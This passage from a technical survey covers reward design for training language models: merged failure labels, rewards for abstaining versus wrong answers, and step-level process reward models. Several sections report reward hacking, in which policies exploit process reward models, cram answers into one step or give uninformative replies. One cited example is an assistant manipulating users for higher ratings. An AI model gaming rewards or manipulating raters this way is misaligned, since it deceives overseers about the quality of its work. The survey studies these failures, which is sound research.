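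Merging rare kinds of failure is sometimes the right choice. A reward model may learn "dangerous" from 20 examples when it couldn't learn four types of danger from five examples each, and the annotators' finer labels remain available if more data arrives. The alternative is to collect more dangerous runs by staging them with dummies or searching old incident footage. Because ArmoRM skips missing ratings, its approach can use 500 staged accidents to train the safety output without anyone rating those robots' punctuality.

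### Two failures at once, and failures nobody listed

A sentence can be both irrelevant and false. Wu and colleagues told workers to give each faulty span only one label, in a fixed order that put irrelevance before factual errors. An irrelevant falsehood therefore counted only as irrelevant, and nobody checked whether it was true. The researchers sensibly left irrelevant sentences out of the fact model's training so that it wouldn't learn to treat them as accurate. Because of the single-label rule, the reported split of errors, 76% irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and 24% factual, understates how many statements were false.

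The order was convenient for annotators but unrelated to severity. If a warehouse rule put "wrong slot" ahead of "hit a person", annotators would label a run with both failures "wrong slot". Asking a separate yes/no question about each failure avoids this, provided annotators can also answer "not checked". Recording an unchecked hazard as "no" trains the reward model to treat the run as safe.

Separate questions can also count one mistake several times. The collision in the warehouse table gets four bad answers because the robot drove into someone and, as a result, also came too close, arrived late and left the slot empty. A plain sum penalises all four. That does little harm for a collision, which deserves a large penalty, but a flat battery could also make a robot late and leave the slot empty, and a sum would penalise that twice.

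A failure that no question covers is harder to handle. Suppose a robot delivers its box perfectly but leaves a trail of hydraulic oil across the floor. It gets full marks on all five questions. A person asked only whether the run was acceptable might well have noticed the oil and said no. A single overall label can therefore catch failures that the attributes miss, which is a good reason to keep one alongside them, as HelpSteer2 does with helpfulness and Zhang and colleagues do with their overall score. A judge who rates the whole answer can also react to things a rubric leaves out, which may be part of why Gunjal and colleagues got better results from one rating with the rubric in view than from a sum of separate verdicts.

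Another option is to write the criteria after seeing the answers. *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses general principles to adapt its criteria to each pair of answers, rather than scoring every answer against a fixed list. A judge comparing two robots can make leaking oil a criterion if only one leaks, but may leave it out if both do.

Huo and colleagues tried to detect such cases automatically. They grouped a reward model's internal representations of labelled answers by attribute and measured how far each new answer lay from the nearest group. An answer far from every group might owe its score to something outside the six attributes, so they left it out of the policy update. The resulting policy beat a reference model in 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% with no answers left out and 54.3% with the same number left out at random. Leaving an answer out keeps a doubtful reward from harming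 the policy, but it doesn't discourage an unforeseen failure. To discourage one, someone would have to look at the discarded answers and add the missing category.

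## Saying "I don't know" and answering wrongly

A language model that can't answer a question can either admit that it doesn't know or make something up. A pass/fail label for correctness marks both as bad. In the warehouse, a robot that can't read a slot number and calls for help would get the same label as one that picks a slot at random.

These two failures are unusually well suited to testing the effect of merging labels. Researchers can train the same model twice on the same questions, once with a shared label for both failures and once with separate labels. An admission of ignorance is easy to recognise, so labelling it separately takes almost no extra work.

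### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. A wrong guess scores the same as abstaining, so guessing is never the worse choice. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to students guessing on a hard exam, and argue that training and tests with such scoring teach models to state falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty.

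Other rewards give a different answer. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering earns $p\,r_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{wrong}}$ on average. This is more than the reward for abstaining when

$$p > \frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input.

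| Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling all three rewards or adding the same number to each doesn't change the threshold, so a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else still has a threshold of 0.

### The same models with two and three levels

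In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two open language models. They used GRPO on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and a judge model decided which answers were right. The two-level reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-level reward differed only in giving 0 for "I don't know". These are average percentages over CRAG and three other benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents to consult:

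| Model | Documents | Levels | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No | Two | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama | No | Three | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama | Yes | Two | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama | Yes | Three | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen | No | Two | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen | No | Three | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen | Yes | Two | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen | Yes | Three | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

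Before training, the models abstained on 8% to 16% of questions. Training with the merged label almost eliminated abstention. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama policy trained with two reward levels was wrong nearly every time, while the one trained with three abstained on 84.5%.

With separate labels, the policy lost one right answer for every 3.4 to 7.5 wrong answers it avoided, depending on the row. That is a good trade unless a right answer does more than three times as much good as a wrong one does harm. Wei and colleagues' main measure, right answers minus wrong ones, gives the two equal weight. The three-level reward scores answers in exactly the same way, so the measure favors that reward.

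The threshold formula predicts the direction of further changes quite well. Wei and colleagues tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for Llama with documents, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The policy abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of CRAG questions, respectively. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. One would expect the second increase to remove more right answers than wrong ones, because it makes the model abstain when its chance of being right is between 0.5 and 0.75.

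### When the policy stops answering

Other models respond much more abruptly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions, with +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The last two columns show how often each trained model abstained.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
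|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so guessing was at least as good as abstaining at the lowest threshold. Granite's starting accuracy was 47%, and its abstention rate jumped when the threshold passed 47%. Qwen started at 67.5% accuracy, and its abstention rate changed gradually. The test had only about 100 questions, but the jump suggests that Granite's abstentions depended on its average accuracy rather than its chance of getting each question right.

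In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse when they used the +1, 0, −1 reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. Abstention rose quickly at the start of training while correct answers became rarer. With the smallest batches, the policy soon abstained on everything, so every reward in every group was 0 and learning stopped.

They trace the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training. If six of eight attempts are wrong and two abstain, GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Favoring abstention is right for that question, but it does harm when the policy also abstains on questions it could have answered.

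*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this spillover. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard questions and tracked it on 500 held-out questions that it could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of attempting them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01, although it still got at least 94% right when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000.

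According to their theory, a model collapses only if answering every question would lose reward on average, which means its average accuracy must be below the threshold. Average reward then starts below zero and rises to zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress on a training chart. The accuracy condition may partly explain why Wei and colleagues avoided collapse. With documents, their untrained Llama model was right on 53% of the CRAG questions it tried, just above the 50% threshold. Gao and colleagues' untrained Llama was right on 41% on NaturalQuestions. But starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues' Qwen model without documents started at 39% on CRAG and still answered about a third of the questions after training.

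Accuracy can also rise during training and carry a policy over the threshold. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on grade-school mathematics with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong one. The model started with 70% accuracy, so answering everything should score worse than abstaining once the penalty exceeds 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model almost stopped answering in both runs. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering in the single run. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to practice improving the answers before abstention replaced them. They checked this explanation on logic problems with a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the starting success rate, so that better answers earned no extra reward. Below the threshold, honesty collapsed in all nine control runs but survived in five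 of the nine matching runs with a real checker. They didn't run this control on the mathematics problems.

### Changing the label from question to question

Gao and colleagues' remedy returns to two reward levels but makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other attempts in the group. If at least one attempt is correct, correct answers get +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1.

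Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, so a group with no right answer has no effect on the policy. The other half use the new labels, which keep some abstention alive. In the second stage, all questions use the new labels. These are the results for Llama on NaturalQuestions:

| Reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
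|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Two levels, abstaining always bad | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Three levels | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| Two levels, regrouped by question | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| Regrouped, with the two-stage method | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

Compared with three levels, the full method raised the share of right answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 5.2. That is an improvement if a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, but not if it is twice as bad. For Qwen, right answers rose by 14.4 points and wrong ones by 19.1, which is worse overall even if the two count equally. Gao and colleagues use a reliability score that ranks their method first for both models, because it heavily penalises a policy for abstaining often.

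The new labels encourage more guessing because one lucky attempt in a group is enough for abstaining to be labelled bad. If the other seven attempts in a group of eight all give an answer, abstaining earns more on average only when an answer's chance of being right is below about 20%, compared with 50% under the three-level reward.

The first stage needs its mixture of rewards because a policy can't learn to abstain if it never abstains during training. When Gao and colleagues used only the plain reward in the first stage, abstention disappeared and the second stage didn't restore it. Jha and colleagues had the same problem with open-ended mathematics. Their Granite model initially abstained on 0.03% of problems, and its abstention rate was zero after reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25.

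### One threshold for every question

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that the three-level reward sets the same threshold of 0.5 for every question, however hard. Their method computes $\hat p$, the share of a group's non-abstaining attempts that are right, and adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention. This adds 0.5 when a quarter of those attempts are right and subtracts 0.5 when three quarters are.

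The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the chance of a right answer is already lower for a hard question. The remedy also doesn't move the threshold, because the adjustment is zero at $\hat p = 0.5$. It only strengthens the incentive to abstain below that point and to answer above it.

Pan and colleagues first added the adjustment to the reward itself. That raised the group's average reward on hard questions, which reduced the advantage of the rare right answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Adding the adjustment to the advantage afterwards avoids this.

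The gains were small. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, the method beat the three-level reward on 17 of 31 datasets with Llama, in a single training run. The paper claims the best scores in five of six categories. But on the six datasets it reports in full, one from each category, the method had the top score without a tie on only one with Llama and two with Qwen3.

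*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, also adjusts for difficulty. Before training, it estimates the chance of a right answer to each question, and it then rewards abstaining more when that chance is low. It also subtracts a penalty meant to prevent collapse.

A better reason to vary the threshold is that some mistakes do more harm than others. A model should be more confident before it states a drug dose than before it names a film. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) put the required confidence $\tau$ in the prompt and set the reward to $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when the probability of being right is above $\tau$. None of their changes to the reinforcement learning gave a consistent gain.

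A separate model that judged whether to release each answer did better than a simpler confidence filter. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it released answers to 30.9% of the questions, up from 20.2% with the filter, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, down from 23.0%. On another dataset, it still scored worse than never answering.

Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO can also undo a chosen confidence threshold, as Che and colleagues show. Suppose the reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer. If seven attempts abstain and one answers, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. The extra penalty for a wrong answer disappears, and the confidence above which answering is better than abstaining falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

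Che and colleagues therefore recommend keeping abstention out of training. The policy always answers and reports its confidence, and the developer later sets the confidence threshold below which it abstains. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models similarly, adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence to a pass/fail reward. If a model reports confidence $c$, the penalty is $(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $c^2$ for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. The average penalty is smallest when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right.

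### Putting "I don't know" on the good side

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also uses two reward levels for every question, but it rewards abstention like a right answer instead of a wrong one. Its Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is 0 if a judge model finds any contradiction between a response and documents retrieved from the web, and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1.

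After training on ordinary user requests, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on those it tried rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy was 20.6%, about the same as before training, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge.

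The threshold formula implies that this reward should make the model abstain unless it is certain. Chen and colleagues prevent this mainly with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Right answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so the model gains nothing by switching from one to the other, and the penalty discourages needless change. When the penalty was too weak, the model earned reward by giving very short, uninformative responses. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

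The two-level reward is also coarse because a long biography gets zero whether it contains one false claim or thirty. A finer reward, based on the share of claims that the documents support, still did worse. The share of false claims in biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8% with the two-level reward and to 51.7% with the finer one. The finer reward also cut the model's score on a test of general chat quality from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the two-level reward. A policy can raise its share of supported claims by adding trivial or irrelevant truths, but under the two-level reward a response with any error still gets zero.

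Which outcomes share a label can therefore matter more than how many labels there are. Chen and colleagues' reward has no more levels than Wei and colleagues' reward, which almost eliminated abstention. Those studies used different models and data, but Gao and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion with one model and one set of questions. With two reward levels, changing which outcomes shared a label with abstention raised the abstention rate from 0% to 50%, close to the 54% with three levels.

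How the answers are regrouped also matters. Wei and colleagues tried a version that counted abstaining as good only on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. For Llama with documents, this reduced wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3%, while using three levels reduced them to 18.8%. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so abstaining still counted as bad on many nearly hopeless questions.

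### What an answer check leaves untested

Most of these rewards come from a program or a judge model that compares the response with a known answer or with documents, not from a reward model trained on preferences. The experiments show what a policy does when two failures get the same reward or different ones, but not whether a reward model would learn the difference from people's choices.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, like most benchmarks, penalise abstention and favour confident guesses. Wei and colleagues' baseline result fits this view: after conventional human-feedback training, Llama with documents was still wrong on 49.6% of questions, compared with 54.1% before. Chen and colleagues also tried a judge model that scored general quality from 0 to 10, and the rate of false claims in long responses rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one of their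 examples, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

Answer checks can also be wrong. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a rule-based check, the policy abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right, probably because the check rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. If a model is right 80% of the time but the check accepts only 60% of its right answers, its apparent accuracy is 48%, and abstaining scores higher on average than answering under the three-level reward.

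A check also needs a known answer or reliable documents. Without either, people can still say which response they prefer, but they may be unable to tell whether the confident one is right.

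## Where the failure happened: step-by-step labels

A person who can't tell whether a long answer is right can often check whether its fourth line follows from its third. A step label records the result of such a check on one part of a run. Researchers call training on step labels "process supervision" and training on the final result alone "outcome supervision". A process reward model learns from step labels and scores each step separately.

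Suppose a problem asks how many boxes a warehouse ships in a week, and a policy writes two ten-step solutions. The first is correct until step 9, which gives 7 × 8 as 54. The second misreads "every day" as "every weekday" in step 1 but has no calculation errors.

| Label | Slip at step 9 | False premise at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | No | No |
| Which step has the first mistake? | 9 | 1 |
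| Are the steps so far correct? | Yes for steps 1 to 8, no for 9 and 10 | No for all ten |

With only an outcome label, GRPO penalises every token in both solutions equally, including the eight good steps in the first. With step labels, training can avoid penalising those eight. But step labels don't record the kind or size of the mistake. They would be the same if the first solution had misread the question at step 9 instead of multiplying wrongly, and the same whether the slip changed the answer by one box or ten thousand. Location is therefore a third distinction, besides kind and severity. The sentence-level rewards in Fine-Grained RLHF recorded both location and kind, but most step labels only mark a step as right or wrong.

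### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems. They trained one copy of a 70-billion-parameter language model on its own solutions that had reached the right answer (outcome supervision), and another to imitate worked solutions written by people (process supervision). Each model then generated 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. People checked the chosen solutions that had right answers for faulty steps.

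| Model learned from | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows show similar results for final answers but very different results for reasoning. One solution from the model trained on final answers includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the right number of face masks.

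Those rows compare two ways of teaching a policy, while the last two rows compare two ways of labelling its mistakes. The difference between the last two is small and could easily be noise, because the share of faulty reasoning ranges from about 0.5% to 8.3% for the outcome reward model and to 6.5% for the process reward model, depending on whether one rater or both had to find the error. The process reward model also had only 1,560 labelled solutions, so the researchers started it from the outcome reward model's weights.

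The outcome reward model did well because it had partly learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. Faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when they trained the policy with an outcome reward model instead of checking final answers directly. A coarse label was enough to teach a finer distinction, at least in a subject where faulty steps usually lead to a wrong answer.

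Lightman and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using harder competition problems and PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human step labels they collected. Given 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, their process reward model picked a correct one for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for an outcome reward model and 70% for majority voting. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment where a large reward model supplied both kinds of label for the same solutions.

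Annotators for PRM800K could mark a step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered doubtful cases, such as a step that was technically valid but a poor idea. When Lightman and colleagues scored solutions, they counted neutral as positive, which reduced the three labels to two.

### Step labels without annotators

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers generate them automatically. The usual method is Monte Carlo estimation. A language model takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it $K$ times, and a program compares each final answer $a_k$ with the known answer $a^*$. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two common ways of turning the results into a label:

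$$\hat{y}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\,\mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*)$$

The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does.

Suppose a step contains a mistake, but the model recovers from it in 10% of continuations. With eight continuations, the step has a 57% chance of receiving a hard label of "correct". A faultless step has the same chance if the problem is so difficult that only 10% of continuations succeed. The method measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that point, not whether the latest step is right.

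The labels also depend on which model finishes the solutions. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models label the same 1,000 solutions, and the labels matched on only 79% of steps.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They tested the resulting reward models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first faulty step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark's score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on faultless ones. The researchers also had each reward model choose the best of eight solutions.

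| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels worked best for finding errors, with less than a third of the data. The order reversed for choosing solutions, but the differences were small, and a simple majority vote (66.2%) beat all three. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward model can lose points on this test for correctly rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

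To fix this, they kept a solution only if the judge model and Monte Carlo estimation agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on that subset found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

Monte Carlo labels are also poorly suited to separating dangerous failures from harmless ones. Suppose a warehouse robot turns into a closed area, and nearly every continuation from there still ends with the box in the right slot. The method will label the turn as a good step, even if it put someone at risk, because the final check only tests whether the box was delivered correctly. The labels can only locate the steps that make a correct delivery less likely.

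### Training with no step labels

Some recent methods don't use step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a model to score steps using outcome labels, on the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is correct. A failed solution must then contain at least one bad step, and the model must learn during training which steps are bad.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, did without known answers as well. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and ask how probable a language model finds those signs. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to a plus after each, provided that the earlier steps also have a plus. The candidates then score as follows:

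| First mistake | Signs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | + − | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Step 3 | + + − | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50 |
| None | + + + | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.22 |

Gadetsky and colleagues score many solutions together, so that the model can use the earlier ones as examples, and then train a reward model to choose error positions that score highly. The joint score could become very high simply because every solution had the same error position, so they had to correct for this.

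This reward model averaged 48.4 across the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same language model judging each solution separately. That is still below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels, although they started from a different model. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

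The more surprising result came when Gadetsky and colleagues used their unsupervised reward model to train policies. A small mathematics model trained with it averaged 47.3% accuracy on three tests, compared with 43.2% when they rewarded correct final answers. With a reward model of the same design trained on human step labels, the policy reached 45.8%, and only if they stopped before it began to exploit the reward model. With a larger policy, training against the human-labelled version collapsed within 50 updates, while training against the unsupervised one lasted the whole run. They don't yet know why, but the result shows that a reward model can be better at finding errors without being safer to train against.

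### Why reasoning models learned mainly from outcomes

Several leading developers trained reasoning models without process reward models, which had looked like the obvious method in 2023. *DeepSeek-R1* learned to reason from program-checked rewards, and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 (2025) didn't use a process reward model either.

DeepSeek tried a process reward model early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the company's reasons for dropping it. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether a step is correct. The learned process reward also led to reward hacking, and retraining the reward model required extra machinery.

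Other developers had the same hacking problem. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of calculating the advantage penalised answers with more steps, so the policy learned to put its whole answer into one very long step. Adding checks on final answers helped, but a run with doubled process rewards still collapsed at training step 365. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a case where the process reward kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell.

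These are good reasons to prefer outcomes when a program can easily check the answer, as it can for most competition mathematics. They apply less to tasks with no such check. They also concern training against step scores over many updates. Using the scores to choose among finished solutions is much less likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes, because the policy never adapts to them.

### What happens after the first mistake

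Most step labels stop at the first error. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first major mistake and labelled every step from there on as incorrect. Zhang and colleagues deleted the steps after the first error. Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling at the first error, partly to simplify their comparison with outcome labels. An outcome label already shows that a failed solution contains a mistake, so the step labels added only its location.

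A more basic reason, according to Gadetsky and colleagues, is that it becomes unclear what "correct" means after a mistake. In the solution that counts only weekdays, step 2 might multiply the daily total by five. The arithmetic is right and follows from step 1, but the result is wrong.

Marking only the first error saves annotators a lot of work, but the labels then don't distinguish between the steps that follow. Nine careful steps from a false premise are labeled the same way as nine lines of nonsense. A later step that corrects the mistake gets a bad label or none. If a robot takes a wrong turn in its second minute and hits a worker in its seventh, the first-error label marks the wrong turn, not the collision.

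Yang and colleagues tested what this does to reward models when a policy corrects itself. They collected two sets of solutions, all with right final answers. Solutions in one set had no faulty steps, while those in the other contained mistakes that the model later fixed. These are the shares that three existing process reward models accepted as correct:

| Reward model | No mistakes | Mistakes, then corrected |
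|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Training a policy against the last of these would discourage it from fixing its own mistakes.

Yang and colleagues instead keep labelling steps after the first error. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong, while a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right. A judge model applied these rules to produce 1.7 million training examples. The resulting reward model reached an F1 of 0.83 on individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative, and picked a correct solution out of 64 for 81.6% of problems from the MATH benchmark, compared with 77.8%. The step-level test presumably favours this model, since models trained on a different convention will label steps after the first error differently, but the solution-picking test doesn't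 have that problem.

How much this matters depends on how often policies correct themselves. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that once a reasoning model reaches a candidate answer, its further reflections mostly confirm it. Self-correction before the first answer may be more common. Even the extended labels don't distinguish carrying an old mistake forward from making a new one.

### Adding the kind of error to its location

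*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a step-level reward model improves when it also learns what kind of error occurred. Its model, PathFinder-PRM, distinguishes math errors, such as bad arithmetic, bad algebra and misapplied formulas, from consistency errors, which contradict the question, an earlier step or a known constraint.

The model processes each step twice. On the first pass, it fills in two blanks at once, one for each kind of error, so that neither label influences the other. On the second pass, it takes both labels as input and fills in a third blank for whether the step is correct and a good next move. The step's reward is the probability the model assigns to a plus in that third blank.

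The first pass should label the slip at step 9 as a math error only and the misread question at step 1 as a consistency error only. The second pass may then give both steps the same low reward, and a policy or search program receives only that number.

Most of the training data came from PRM800K. Pala and colleagues gave positive steps a plus on all three labels. Neutral steps got a plus on both error checks and a minus on the third label, which preserved the distinction that Lightman and colleagues had dropped. Negative steps had no error type, so a 32-billion-parameter language model supplied one. The researchers discarded cases where the model found no error in a step that people had marked as wrong. Some automatically labelled solutions brought the dataset to about 400,000 solutions.

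They then trained two reduced versions. One kept the two passes but used a single label for all errors. The other skipped the first pass and learned only the final correctness label. The table also includes a strong competing model trained on about 1.5 million automatically labelled examples. PRMBench tests for subtle faults such as circular reasoning. In the search test, a policy repeatedly proposed eight options for the next step, and the reward model chose one.

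| Reward model | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathFinder-PRM | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| Error kinds merged | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| No error labels | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 46.8 |

Merging the two kinds lowered all three scores, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The search result is an average over six sets of problems, and nearly all of its 2.9-point drop comes from two competition sets with 30 and 40 problems. The full model solved six more problems than the merged one across those two sets, and its gains and losses on the other four almost cancel out.

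The 0.4-point drop on PRMBench is probably too small to mean anything, since adding 150,000 more automatically labelled solutions to the training data changed that score by 0.3. The merged version also did slightly better (70.0 against 68.7) on steps that contradict earlier ones, where the consistency label should help most.

The best evidence comes from ProcessBench, which has 3,400 solutions. Distinguishing kinds of error raised scores on all four of its parts, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. The version that merged the kinds did no better there than the version with no error labels, so a separate warning of an error helped only when it also identified the kind.

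Pala and colleagues also compare their model, PathFinder-PRM, with one that Zhang and colleagues trained only on PRM800K. When trained only on that dataset, PathFinder-PRM scored 65.2 on ProcessBench, while Zhang and colleagues' model scored 58.5. But the version of PathFinder-PRM without error labels scored 64.9, so the error labels account for only 0.3 of the 6.7-point difference, and the rest must come from other differences in the training.

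These results all come from models with 7 billion parameters, and Pala and colleagues list a single random seed. The experiments show that naming the type of error can make a reward model somewhat better at finding errors. They don't test whether a policy would learn anything from the error types, because the policy never receives them.

### Errors that a computer can locate

When a program crashes, the interpreter usually reports the type of error and the line. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used this information in *RLTF*, a method for training code-writing models on feedback from tests. They combined tiered rewards like Shojaee and colleagues' with penalties that depended on the type of error. The penalty for some errors, such as using an undefined name, applied only to the offending line, while for others it applied to the whole program.

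This is about the easiest way to label a failure's kind and location, but it covers only some failures. Most of the failures that Sijwali and Saha examined were wrong outputs, which come with no line number. Even for a crash, the reported line is where the program stopped, which may be far from the mistake. If line 3 reads the input incorrectly, the program may not fail until line 40.

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) gets labels for ordinary lines by having a stronger model rewrite a program one line at a time and running the result. The new line gets a good label if the program still works and a bad one if it breaks. The method locates faults that never cause a crash, but its labels again distinguish only right from wrong.

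*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids learned step scores. Each building block of a program declares its input and output types, and a checker tests every step against those declarations. A policy can't fool this check in the way it can fool a reward model. But the check covers only types, so a payroll program that takes in a salary and returns the wrong tax can still pass.

### When steps have no agreed right answer

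Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, and Uesato and colleagues warned that mathematics may be a special case. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also encourages sound steps. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the outcome, as in their example of an assistant that manipulates its users into giving it higher ratings. Cutting close to a worker to save time is another example. Outcome labels reward both, so good step labels have a larger potential benefit in such cases than in mathematics.

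Good step labels are also harder to get, and people disagree about them even in grade-school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed 92% of the time when they looked for the first mistake in the training solutions. When they had to decide whether a solution with the right answer contained any faulty step, Cohen's kappa was only 0.34. One annotator marked a solution as faulty because it contained a blank line.

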